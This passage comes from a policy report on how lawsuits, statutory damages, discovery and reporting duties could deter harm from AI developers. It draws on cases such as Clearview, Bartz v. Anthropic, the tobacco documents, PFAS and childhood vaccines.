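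European regulators began with much stronger legal powers. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* describes complaints that campaigners filed in five countries in May 2021. Italy fined Clearview less than nine months later, while the ACLU's case took almost two years. But Clearview has no office in the European Union, and the Austrian privacy group noyb says the company ignored the fines and bans.

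| Action | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ACLU suit in Illinois | Consent order, May 2022 | No private customers |
| US class actions | 23% stake, set aside July 2026 | No money for the class yet |
| Italy | €20 million fine, February 2022 | Ignored |
| United Kingdom | £7.6 million fine, May 2022 | Under appeal |
| Greece | €20 million fine, July 2022 | Ignored |
| France | €25.2 million in fines, 2022–2023 | Ignored |
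| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine, September 2024 | Ignored |

The Dutch decision also imposed four orders, with further penalties if Clearview disobeyed them, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. Solomon (2025), a Greek investigative outlet, found that Clearview had paid none of the European Union fines and had apparently not deleted Europeans' data. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria that could send Clearview's managers to prison. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) describes the complaint as a test of whether criminal prosecution can succeed where fines have not.

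Britain is the only one of these countries where Clearview contested its fine. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023, and a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in 2025. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company was back in court in October 2026, still arguing that British privacy law does not cover its work for foreign governments.

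The Clearview case is weaker evidence for private lawsuits than it first appears. The ACLU succeeded where European regulators failed largely because it sued in the country where Clearview operates. A European who won damages at home would also have struggled to collect them. In addition, the order that changed Clearview's conduct was an injunction, and statutory damages have so far produced nothing.

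However, a regulator may not collect its fines even when the company has offices nearby. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that the Irish data protection regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million. A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and companies can appeal.

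### Napster

Copyright law has used damages set by statute for much longer. An American copyright owner who registered a work in time can claim between $750 and $150,000 for it without proving lost sales. The amount depends on how serious the infringement was, and can be as low as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was breaking the law.

Napster, a service that let people copy music files from one another's computers, started in June 1999. Record companies sued that December. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in July 2000, but an appeals court suspended it during the appeal, then upheld most of it in February 2001. Napster closed its file-sharing service that July, 19 months after the suit began, and went bankrupt the next year.

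An injunction closed Napster, although the possible damages would have ruined it anyway. The record companies got their injunction more easily than an AI plaintiff would today, because courts in California then presumed that copyright infringement caused irreparable harm, a presumption they have since abandoned. The injunction also had little industry-wide effect at first, because users moved to Kazaa, LimeWire and other services, some of which had no central index that a judge could order closed. The record companies were still suing LimeWire in 2010.

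### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest payment over AI so far also came from copyright law. In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from two pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that AI companies could train models on books they had bought legally, but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). He let the case proceed as a class action in July, and in August, a year after the suit began, the two sides agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

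The size of the class explains much of this speed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the number of eligible works at 482,460. Anthropic would have owed about $362 million at $750 a work and $72 billion at $150,000 a work. The settlement comes to about $3,000 a work, or 2% of that maximum, but even a small chance of losing $72 billion gives a company good reason to avoid a trial.

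The violations were also easy to count. Each eligible book had a copyright registration and a standard identifying number, and the plaintiffs could match those against the files Anthropic had downloaded. Nobody had to work out what a particular author had lost. But authors whose publishers had not registered their books in time got nothing.

Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites estimates that fewer than 10% of eligible people take part in a typical class action. It puts the payment at about $3,127 per claimed work after costs, which authors often have to split equally with their publishers. Several appeals followed the final approval in July 2026 and may delay payment. Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027.

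The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, subject to its duties to preserve evidence. Some authors wanted Anthropic to delete its models too, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that this went beyond what the settlement could provide. Anthropic also stated that it had not used any of the pirated books in question to train any model it had released commercially.

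The threat of copyright suits probably changed Anthropic's conduct before anyone sued. According to Alsup's 2025 ruling, the company grew less keen on pirated books for legal reasons and began to buy and scan printed ones. But a model trained on purchased books is no less likely to help someone make a weapon or encourage a teenager's self-harm. *Bartz* shows that a fixed sum per violation can make an AI company pay a great deal within a year or two, but for a harm that has little to do with how dangerous its models are.

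### Robocalls continued anyway

A 1991 federal law lets Americans claim $500 for each illegal automated call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law wilfully. Lawyers file many such suits, and some have won large sums, including a $61 million judgment against the television company Dish Network. Yet Americans received roughly 50 billion automated calls in 2024, although some were legal, such as pharmacy reminders.

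The law works against companies that can be identified and can pay. Many of the worst callers operate from abroad, fake their caller ID and own little that a court could seize. Public enforcement has had the same trouble. Between 2015 and early 2019, the FCC imposed $208 million in robocall fines and collected less than $7,000. Fixed damages do not help when nobody can find the defendant, so they would not help against an anonymous group that released a dangerous AI model.

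### Seventeen billion dollars for fingerprint scans

Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for White Castle, a hamburger chain, and had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay slips and use the computer. She sued because the company had scanned her fingerprint for years without the consent Illinois requires. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that every scan was a separate violation.

White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers, or almost $1.8 million each, although nobody had stolen or misused their fingerprints. The majority replied that judges could award less and suggested that the legislature reconsider the law. In August 2024 Illinois limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind. That change in counting alone would reduce the total to $9.5 million, for 9,500 negligent violations at the same sum each.

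Judges may also reduce very large totals on constitutional grounds. In 2019 a jury found that the marketing company ViSalus had made about 1.85 million illegal calls, which at $500 each came to $925 million. An appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether such a large award violated the company's right to due process. The *Bartz* court cited the risk of such a reduction as a reason for authors to accept $3,000 a work. A company can therefore expect to pay much less than the statute seems to require, but it can't predict the amount.

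### Standing, and who gets the money

The *Rosenbach* ruling applies only to Illinois law. A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury, even if Congress has set fixed damages for the violation. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages, because nobody outside the company had seen the false label in the others' files.

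State courts don't have to follow this rule, and many Illinois biometric cases stay there. A federal law that promised $1,000 to every user of an untested AI model would be much more vulnerable to the rule, because most users would not have been harmed.

Some class actions also pay lawyers well and give most victims nothing. Google agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle claims that it had disclosed users' search terms to other websites. About $2 million would have gone to the lawyers and most of the rest to universities and other organisations. The class had 129 million members, and all but the few named plaintiffs would have received nothing. The Supreme Court set aside the settlement's approval in 2019 because the lower courts had not properly checked whether the plaintiffs had standing to sue.

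Who receives the money may matter less than it seems, because deterrence depends on how much the company pays. But lawyers who can earn a good fee from a quick settlement may accept too little, and class members with a few dollars at stake have little reason to stop them. Judges can limit the fee. In *Bartz*, the lawyers first asked for $300 million and later for $187.5 million, but received $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund. That was still 3.75 times what they would have charged for their hours at their normal rates.

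### What would count as a violation by a dangerous model

Laws that set statutory damages suit face scans and copied books because a court can say what the company did wrong, count how often it did so and identify whom it wronged. A similar law for AI models would need a unit to count, and the choice of unit would largely determine the penalty.

Suppose a state requires certain safety tests before the release of a powerful model, and sets damages at $1,000 per violation. A company skips the tests, and 50 million people use the model for 100 conversations each.

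| What counts as one violation | Damages |
|---|---|
| Each release | $1,000 |
| Each user | $50 billion |
| Each conversation | $5 trillion |

None of these sums depends on how dangerous the model is. A developer would owe far more for a harmless model with many users than for a dangerous one with few, and might owe nothing for a model it used only internally.

A better unit for statutory damages would be an event close to the harm, such as each fake nude image of a real person or each conversation in which a chatbot encourages a child's self-harm. These harms have identifiable victims and leave records that lawyers can count. California has taken a step in this direction with a law that lets people injured by violations of its companion chatbot rules claim at least $1,000 per violation.

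There is no such unit for counting damages when a model might help someone create a pathogen. Before an attack, nobody can say who the victims will be, and a fixed sum for every user would go to people who were in no more danger than anyone else. After an attack, there would be deaths and illnesses to prove, and $1,000 per victim would add almost nothing to the claims.

Companies would also tend to fix whatever the law counts as a violation. Many Illinois employers responded to the biometric law by handing out consent forms and keeping their fingerprint scanners, which was a reasonable result for a law about consent. An AI developer that owed damages for each missing test report would probably produce the reports, but whether the tests could detect a serious danger would depend on who designed them.

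## Discovery as a source of information about danger

Outsiders can't judge whether a developer's safety tests are any good without seeing them. Discovery can give them access, because it obliges a company to hand over records it would not otherwise publish. But often only the other side's lawyers see these records, so the public learns nothing from them.

### What a plaintiff can demand

In federal court, each side can ask for anything relevant to a claim or defence, if the effort is proportionate to the case. For an AI company, this could include emails, chat messages, test results and drafts of safety reports. The plaintiff's lawyers can send up to 25 written questions, which the company must answer under oath, and question up to ten witnesses for a day each, or more if the judge agrees. They can also make the company name somebody to testify on its behalf about a subject, such as how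 it tested a model. Outsiders such as suppliers and auditors must also produce documents if subpoenaed. Confidential legal advice is exempt. A company that destroys evidence can be fined or, in extreme cases, lose the suit automatically.

Discovery usually starts after the lawyers have met to plan it, often two or three months after the company receives the complaint. The company then has 30 days to respond to a request for documents. Many judges postpone discovery until they have ruled on a motion to dismiss, and disputes over particular documents can add months. Most countries outside the United States allow plaintiffs much less discovery, although new European Union rules let courts order some disclosure.

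An agency can start gathering information earlier than a private plaintiff can. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate a company just to check that it is obeying the law. Some agencies can also inspect premises or require companies to report certain events.

| Method | When it can start | What it covers | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
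| Discovery | After somebody sues | Whatever is relevant to the suit | Both sides, and the public if a document reaches open court |
| Agency subpoena | On suspicion, or to check compliance | Whatever is relevant to the investigation | The agency |
| Inspection | Whenever a statute allows it | What inspectors find | The agency |
| Reporting duty | When a listed event occurs | What the company puts in its report | The agency, and sometimes the public |

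Judges and scholars usually describe discovery as a way to reach accurate verdicts and encourage settlements. Zambrano (2020), in *Discovery as Regulation*, argues that it also serves the same purpose as an agency subpoena. Congress relies on private plaintiffs to enforce many of its statutes, and those plaintiffs need investigative powers like those of the SEC, the FTC or the EPA to do so. Lawyers and agencies can both demand documents without first asking a judge, and the company normally pays to find them. Zambrano thinks the prospect of disclosure deters harm and changes how whole industries behave.

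His argument applies to AI injury suits only by analogy. As a review in Jotwell explains, he bases it on laws that Congress deliberately chose to enforce mainly through private lawsuits. Congress has made no such choice about dangerous AI. The size of the deterrent effect is also unknown. *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse* (2018) says that critics of discovery look mostly at its costs and seldom at its public benefits, but acknowledges that reliable evidence about discovery is very limited.

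### The tobacco documents

The largest release of company records through litigation began with a leak. In 1994 a whistleblower copied a few thousand pages from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and somebody sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In a 1963 document, the company's lawyer wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Glantz gave the documents to the university library. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, Brown & Williamson sued to get them back and lost. Glantz and his colleagues used them for five articles that a leading medical journal published together in July 1995.

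Minnesota's lawsuit produced far more, giving the state millions of pages from the tobacco companies in discovery. The state's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, would not settle unless the public could read them. Glantz (2021), in *Tobacco documents*, writes that this demand broke with precedent. The 1998 settlement required the companies to open two depositories, in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England. Later that year, the Master Settlement Agreement required most of the companies to also put the documents online. UCSF's archive started with 40 million pages and has since grown to more than 103 million, including papers from the e-cigarette maker Juul, according to Glantz in *UCSF adds 117k Juul documents to Truth Tobacco documents Library*.

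Researchers have cited the library's documents in more than 1,000 publications. Tobacco companies had done a good deal of research that they never meant to publish, and *A framework for developing an evidence-based, comprehensive tobacco control program* notes that much of the evidence on the toxicity of second-hand smoke is in these files. The documents also let scientists check work that the companies had promoted. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study* used about 500 of them to re-examine an industry-backed study of how much smoke non-smokers breathe in. The paper separated the results by whether smoking was allowed and reached different conclusions from those the industry had reported.

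The documents also mattered legally. In 1996 the FDA used company records to argue that cigarette makers intended nicotine to act as a drug, but its attempt to regulate cigarettes failed. In 2006, in a civil suit brought by the Justice Department, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had broken federal racketeering law by misleading the public for years. Her ruling also required them to keep publishing litigation documents until 2021.

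But the archive has gaps. *Tobacco Company Efforts* reports that the companies still withhold some important documents as privileged or confidential. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* notes that the companies had a history of destroying records. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* reports that Japan Tobacco did not have to open its files because it was not part of the Master Settlement Agreement.

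The public owes most of this archive to Minnesota's attorney general. The state could refuse a large payment in return for silence, which a dying smoker would find very hard to do. States have since demanded that other industries make documents public. Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review* lists more than two million documents from Juul's settlement with six states and the District of Columbia, and more than six million in an archive on opioids.

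### PFAS: from a farmer's cattle to a national limit

A private lawsuit uncovered the danger of PFOA, a synthetic chemical that DuPont used to make Teflon. PFOA belongs to a family of chemicals called PFAS, which hardly break down in nature and can stay in the human body for years. DuPont's plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, released PFOA into the air and the Ohio River starting in the 1950s.

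In the late 1990s a local farmer, Wilbur Tennant, blamed waste from DuPont for killing his cattle. Parkersburg's lawyers turned him away. Rob Bilott, whose firm in Ohio usually defended companies against environmental claims, filed a federal suit for him in 1999. An article quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lawyer "became DuPont's worst nightmare" by uncovering toxic pollution* (2016) describes how Bilott got a court order for all of DuPont's documents on PFOA and received dozens of boxes of unsorted papers.

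The papers showed that DuPont had studied PFOA's effects on its workers for decades. In 1981 it had looked at the pregnancies of women exposed at the plant. It also knew that PFOA had reached public drinking water at levels above the company's own limit.

On 6 March 2001 Bilott sent copies of DuPont's documents to the EPA. DuPont asked a court to stop him from sharing his findings with the government, but the court refused. This is the main difference from the Melton family's suit against GM, in which a protective order kept similar evidence from the car safety regulator.

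Federal law had long required chemical companies to tell the EPA about evidence of a substantial risk. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and to spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called the $10.25 million its largest civil administrative penalty under any environmental law. Seven of the eight alleged violations were failures to report risk information, according to ENR, and DuPont admitted no liability.

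The EPA already knew something about PFAS. A timeline by the environmental campaign group EWG records that 3M, another manufacturer, told the agency in 1998 that a related chemical, PFOS, was building up in people's blood. The EPA was auditing 3M's studies when Bilott wrote. His documents added what DuPont knew about PFOA but had not reported.

The litigation also led to new research. In 2001 residents whose water contained PFOA brought a class action, and in the settlement DuPont agreed to fund a panel of three epidemiologists acceptable to both sides. The panel drew on a health survey of about 69,000 people. By 2012 it had found a probable link between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. DuPont had agreed not to dispute those links in later suits, and in 2017 it and a former subsidiary settled about 3,500 injury claims for $671 million.

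National rules took much longer. In 2006 DuPont and seven other companies agreed, at the EPA's request, to phase out PFOA by 2015. But the EPA set no enforceable limits for drinking water until April 2024, 23 years after it received Bilott's documents. Those limits were 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS. DuPont's own limit for PFOA in the 1990s had been 1 part per billion, 250 times as high.

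Even the 2024 limits may not all survive. In May 2026 the EPA proposed giving water systems until 2031, two years longer, to meet the limits for PFOA and PFOS, and dropping its requirements for four other PFAS. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* reports that a federal appeals court heard a challenge to the limits in September 2026. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) reports that the EPA had not finalised either proposal by 21 November, so the 2024 requirements still applied.

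Tennant's suit therefore got the evidence to a regulator within two years, far sooner than DuPont would have volunteered it. The plaintiffs had no control over what the regulator did with the evidence.

### Evidence under seal

Most discovery never reaches the public, usually because of a protective order like the one in the Melton case. Unless the case goes to trial, a document normally becomes public only if a lawyer files it to support an argument, and even then the judge can seal it.

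Reuters tried to measure how often court secrecy hides a danger. Its reporters reviewed 115 of the largest groups of federal product-liability cases from the previous 20 years, covering nearly 250,000 death and injury claims. Claims Journal (2019) reports that judges had let the parties seal information relevant to public health and safety in 55 of the 115. Levine and Girion (2019) told Congress in their testimony, *The Federal Judiciary in the 21st Century*, that judges gave no reason for the secrecy in 85% of these cases, although the law requires them to weigh it against the public interest. The reporters counted a case only when public papers made clear what the sealed ones were about, so 55 may be too low.

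Levine and Girion described several examples:

- **OxyContin:** When West Virginia sued Purdue, the judge let the company's marketing records stay sealed, and the 2004 settlement kept them hidden. He unsealed them nearly 12 years later, after the Los Angeles Times had reported on their contents.
- **Remington rifles:** From the early 1980s, one judge after another sealed evidence that a popular hunting rifle could fire by accident. In 2014 a judge refused to do so, and the papers showed that the company had known of the fault since the late 1940s. Nearly 200 people had died in shootings blamed on it.
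- **GM roofs:** Records showing that GM knew stronger roofs would save lives stayed secret through ten years of lawsuits. A judge released them in 2004 to plaintiffs who wanted to give them to regulators, and the government raised its standard for roof strength in 2009.

Levine and Girion also reported that the products in just a few of these cases, including opioids, allegedly killed or badly hurt hundreds of thousands of people after the evidence was sealed. We can't tell from this figure how many of those deaths and injuries earlier disclosure would have prevented. After the FDA strengthened OxyContin's warning in 2001, for example, doctors kept prescribing more of it.

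Secrecy persists because it protects companies' reputations, helps judges clear their dockets, and spares plaintiffs' lawyers a fight that would delay their clients' money. It also has legitimate uses. A company will probably hand over documents with less resistance if it knows its trade secrets are safe. Some information about AI is also dangerous to release. For example, a judge ought to seal a test report that explains how to get instructions for a biological weapon out of a model.

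Narrower court orders could solve much of the problem by keeping documents from the public but letting lawyers give regulators evidence of danger. NHTSA recommended this in 2016. In 2017 it opened an inquiry into Goodyear tyres on motor homes, and Boing Boing (2019), quoting Reuters, reports that it was able to do so partly because an Arizona judge had released the company's records. The proposed Sunshine in Litigation Act would restrict secrecy about public hazards, but Congress has considered versions of it for decades without passing one.

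### Which dangers discovery reaches

A plaintiff can demand only what is relevant to her own case. If a chatbot encouraged her son to kill himself, she can probably get the company's research on self-harm. Such suits have already led to allegations that OpenAI rushed testing of its GPT-4o model. She has no claim to the company's tests of whether the model could help someone make a virus, but an agency with suitable powers could ask for them immediately.

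A lawsuit over a small injury sometimes uncovers a larger danger. Tennant sued over harm to his cows, and his lawyer found a chemical in the drinking water of tens of thousands of people. The case led to that discovery because the same pollutant had harmed both the cows and the people. Evidence that a chatbot's conversations harmed teenagers has little connection with evidence about biological weapons, although both might show how carefully the company tests its models. Lawsuits about young users of Meta's platforms have likewise produced internal research on those users.

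### Other people's conversations

Discovery can also expose people who have nothing to do with the case. The tobacco archive contains letters from ordinary smokers to the companies, and UCSF's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes an answer for people who wonder why their names are in the archive. Discovery against an AI company could expose far more intimate records than these letters.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train ChatGPT. OpenAI accused the newspaper of manipulating the chatbot into repeating its articles, so the Times wanted to see what ordinary users' conversations contained. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had chosen to delete. The order exempted some business customers, and the general duty to keep new chats ended that September.

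The two sides then argued over a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, saying that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing details that identified users. She thought that removing those details, together with a protective order, gave users enough privacy. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026.

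The plaintiffs had a good reason to want the whole sample, because a company that chooses which logs count as relevant can leave out the worst ones. The same would be true in a suit about how often a chatbot encourages self-harm, but those conversations would be much more sensitive than ones about the news. Removing names and addresses does little to protect a user who has described her illness, her job and her town. To protect users' privacy, a court could instead appoint an independent expert to search the logs on the company's own computers and report only the results.

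### A reason not to look

The threat of discovery may also deter companies from creating evidence. Ramakrishnan makes the fullest version of this argument for AI. A company that tests its product and records the results can use the record to show that it took reasonable care. But the same record may help a victim prove that the product caused her injury. It may also show that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. A company that considers only its own interest may therefore prefer not to learn how dangerous its product is.

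Suppose a developer can spend $1 million to find out whether its new model helps criminals break into hospital computers. There is a 10% chance that it does. Fixing the flaw would cost $30 million, and leaving it in place would cause $100 million of harm. But victims would struggle to prove which model the criminals had used, so they would have only a 20% chance of winning a lawsuit.

| | Don't test | Test, and fix any flaw |
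|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | $0 | $1 million |
| Expected cost of the fix | $0 | $3 million |
| Expected damages | $2 million | $0 |
| **Total for the company** | **$2 million** | **$4 million** |
| Expected harm to other people | $10 million | $0 |

The test costs $4 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, but the company saves $2 million by skipping it. Testing and then releasing the flawed model anyway would probably be the company's worst choice, since the victims' lawyers would find the test report.

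Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not remove this incentive and could make it stronger. If a victim only has to prove that the model caused her injury, evidence of causation becomes even more dangerous to the company. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run it. Releasing them makes misuse more likely but much harder to trace, whereas a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can log what customers do. Under negligence, a developer that released the weights without good reason might be held liable for that choice, which gives it a reason to hesitate that strict liability does not.

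The problem affects many industries, but Ramakrishnan thinks it is worse in AI for two reasons. First, makers of cars and chemicals also answer to regulators that can demand tests or punish a failure to report, which partly offsets the fear of lawsuits. AI developers face no comparable regime. Second, society depends on the developers to identify the risks, because they employ most of the leading experts and have the newest models. Nobody yet understands very well how an AI system might escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. If liability discourages research on these questions, outsiders can't easily do it instead.

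The historical evidence supports only part of this argument. DuPont studied PFOA for decades and the cigarette companies ran large research programmes, so the risk of lawsuits did not stop them from investigating, though they concealed what they found. However, we know about these companies because they kept records, and a company that never tested its product would leave no documents for anyone to discover. Testing can also help a company defend itself. In its answer to a suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI cited its safety tests as proof that it had taken reasonable care.

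Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could change the incentive by making developers pay more when they have failed to look. If a developer loses a suit, it could owe extra damages because

- it did not discover and disclose the harmful incident, or take reasonable steps to do so,
- it did not hire competent, independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk regularly, or
- after a catastrophe, it turned out to have left out a precaution that a comparable developer was using, and that precaution might have prevented the harm.

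After a catastrophe, directors and senior managers could also have to pay personally if they had failed to take a precaution such as hiring outside investigators.

In the hospital example, an extra $150 million in damages for failing to test would raise the company's expected payout from $2 million to $5 million, making the test the cheaper choice. But the extra damages work only if victims have a fair chance of winning. If that chance were 10%, the company would expect to pay $2.5 million and would again skip the test.

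Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because very dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are appearing, and that the law must require developers to investigate the risks and must give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

### What companies must report without a suit

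Some laws already require companies to report dangers without anyone having to sue. In 2021 NHTSA ordered car makers to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems. Within about ten months it had nearly 400 reports, 273 of them about Teslas. No lawsuit could have collected crash reports from a dozen manufacturers so quickly. But the reports depended on what the companies knew and were willing to disclose, and Cruise later paid penalties for omitting from its reports that one of its robotaxis had dragged a pedestrian.

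California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies a similar approach to the most powerful AI models. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise those assessments when they release a new model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. They must also send summaries to the office of the catastrophic risks from models they use only inside the company. An injured customer's lawyers would be unlikely to see those summaries. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

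These laws fill many of the gaps in discovery, but lawsuits can still reveal much that the laws leave out. California counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so one teenager's suicide would not normally qualify. A published summary is much less informative than the emails of the engineers who ran the tests. Developers can black out trade secrets and security details, and the state keeps incident reports confidential. The state's first annual summary of those reports, with the companies' names removed, is not due until 2027.

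A duty to report also does not guarantee that a company will comply. DuPont had such a duty when it studied its pregnant workers in 1981, but it did not report what it found, and the EPA learned of this twenty years later from a farmer's lawyer. California protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives officials another way to find out. A lawsuit over a single death might also alert officials, if the company's files mention an incident that it should have reported.

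## Whether courts can judge technical risk

In most American injury suits, jurors without technical training decide what a company's test results prove, under a judge who may also hear unrelated cases such as contract disputes.

Critics of lawsuits expect juries to make mistakes about technical risk. Jurors see one badly injured person but never meet the people the product has helped, and the experts they hear are chosen and paid by each side. They may therefore blame a safe product for an illness it did not cause, or clear a dangerous one because its maker hired the more persuasive witness. One jury's verdict also does not bind the next, so a company can win in one county and lose in another over the same design, and still not know what it should have done.

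Smokers lost their lawsuits against tobacco companies for forty years, which suggests that courts can clear a dangerous product. Critics worry more that courts will find a safe product dangerous, because that mistake can drive useful products off the market.

### How court errors deter useful activity

The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, modelled this danger. In their model some companies have safe designs, for which extra precautions achieve nothing, and others have unsafe designs, for which precautions are worth the money. After an accident, a court can see whether the company took the precautions but may misjudge whether it needed to. A company goes ahead only if

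b − e ≥ cp + L,

where b is what the activity is worth to society, e is the part of that value the company cannot collect, c is the cost of precautions, p is 1 if the company takes them and 0 if it doesn't, and L is what it expects to pay in lawsuits.

Suppose a company wants to build a plant that stores electricity in batteries. The plant would be worth $15 million to the region, but the company would earn only $2 million because it cannot charge everyone who benefits from a steadier supply. A serious fire would cause $100 million in harm. The chance of a fire like that is 10% with a safe design, but an unsafe design raises it to 20% unless the company spends $8 million on extra equipment. The court misjudges the design one time in four.

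| Design, without the equipment | Chance of a fire | Chance of losing in court | Expected payment at full damages | Expected payment at half damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10% | 25% | $2.5 million | $1.25 million |
| Unsafe | 20% | 75% | $15 million | $7.5 million |

At full damages, the company with the safe design expects to pay more than it would earn, so it doesn't build. The region loses a plant worth $5 million more than the harm it would probably do. If courts never erred, they would not hold this company liable, and the company would build the plant.

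A regulator can help by examining designs beforehand, even if it also makes mistakes. If approval halves the damages, the safe plant is built, but a company whose unsafe design was approved by mistake still chooses not to build. Companies that fail the examination face full damages, so any that build anyway will buy the equipment. Schwartzstein and Shleifer would let approval block lawsuits completely only if the activity is worth having even when companies are careless. They think this may be true of some medicines with very large benefits, but not of cars or aeroplanes.

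Court error alone is not enough to make this case for regulation. If the battery company could collect the full $15 million, an expected payment of $2.5 million would not stop it. The argument therefore applies to an AI developer only if its products are worth much more to society than the developer earns from them. That is plausible for a model that speeds up medical research, and less so for a companion chatbot.

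### Silicone breast implants

Surgeons began using silicone breast implants in 1962, fourteen years before the FDA could regulate them. Manufacturers kept changing the design, apparently with little or no testing beforehand, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999). Some implants ruptured, and some women and doctors suspected that leaking silicone caused lupus and other diseases of the immune system and connective tissue.

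In 1991 the FDA asked manufacturers of silicone-gel breast implants for evidence that the implants were safe, and found their answers insufficient. In 1992 it restricted the implants to women taking part in a clinical study. The FDA said it did this because safety data were missing. It had not found that the implants caused disease.

Women were already suing, and the Los Angeles Times' *$3.75-Billion Settlement OKd in Implant Suits* reported that plaintiffs had won most of the dozen or so cases heard by juries, some with awards of several million dollars. The 1994 settlement soon collapsed. Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in May 1995, and CNNfn's *Dow Corning reaches deal* (1998) reported that it later agreed to pay $3.2 billion to more than 170,000 women. The company still denied that its implants caused the diseases.

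The research supported Dow Corning on that point. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, reviewed 17 studies of connective tissue disease and found it no more common in women with implants than in other women. The first juries decided without most of this research because the strong studies appeared only in the 1990s.

But the suits had some basis, because the same review found that ruptures, infections, pain and hardened scar tissue were frequent enough to be the main safety problem with implants. A jury would have had good reason to punish a manufacturer for selling a barely tested product, but many of the plaintiffs made other claims. The Institute of Medicine noted that although court proceedings are no substitute for scientific inquiry, material from discovery in the suits had made its report more complete and accurate. Research after the 1999 review linked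 implants to a rare lymphoma, according to the National Center for Health Research's *Breast Implants*.

The FDA kept its restriction until November 2006, seven years after the review. Regulators and juries had both acted against the implants before the evidence was in, and the FDA took longer than the juries to change course.

### Childhood vaccines

Vaccines are closer to the case Schwartzstein and Shleifer had in mind. Vaccinating a child also protects other children, so a manufacturer cannot collect the full value of what it sells.

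In the early 1980s, more parents began to sue over the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for seizures and brain damage. The Supreme Court described the result in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Plaintiffs filed nine suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the middle of the decade. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated that its possible liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine, and when it had production problems in 1984, supplies ran short.

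Many of these claims were probably mistaken. In 2006 Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 people whose brain damage had been blamed on the whooping cough vaccine, and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. No court in the 1980s could have ordered that test, because nobody had yet connected the gene with the disease.

Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault scheme, which began taking claims in 1988. A family applies to a special federal court programme instead of suing the manufacturer, and does not have to prove that anyone was careless. If the child had an injury on an official list within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the awards. The law limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000.

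The scheme kept manufacturers in business and has paid out more than $5 billion, but it removed much of the pressure that lawsuits put on vaccine design. In *Bruesewitz* the Supreme Court held that families cannot sue a manufacturer for failing to design a safer vaccine. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that nobody would now make manufacturers keep up with scientific advances.

A similar scheme for AI would need a list of injuries that its administrators could recognise without a trial. Doctors could draw one up for vaccines because a vaccine affects everyone in much the same way. A list for AI would be harder to write because a single model can cause harms as different as suicide, libel and bank theft.

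### Roundup

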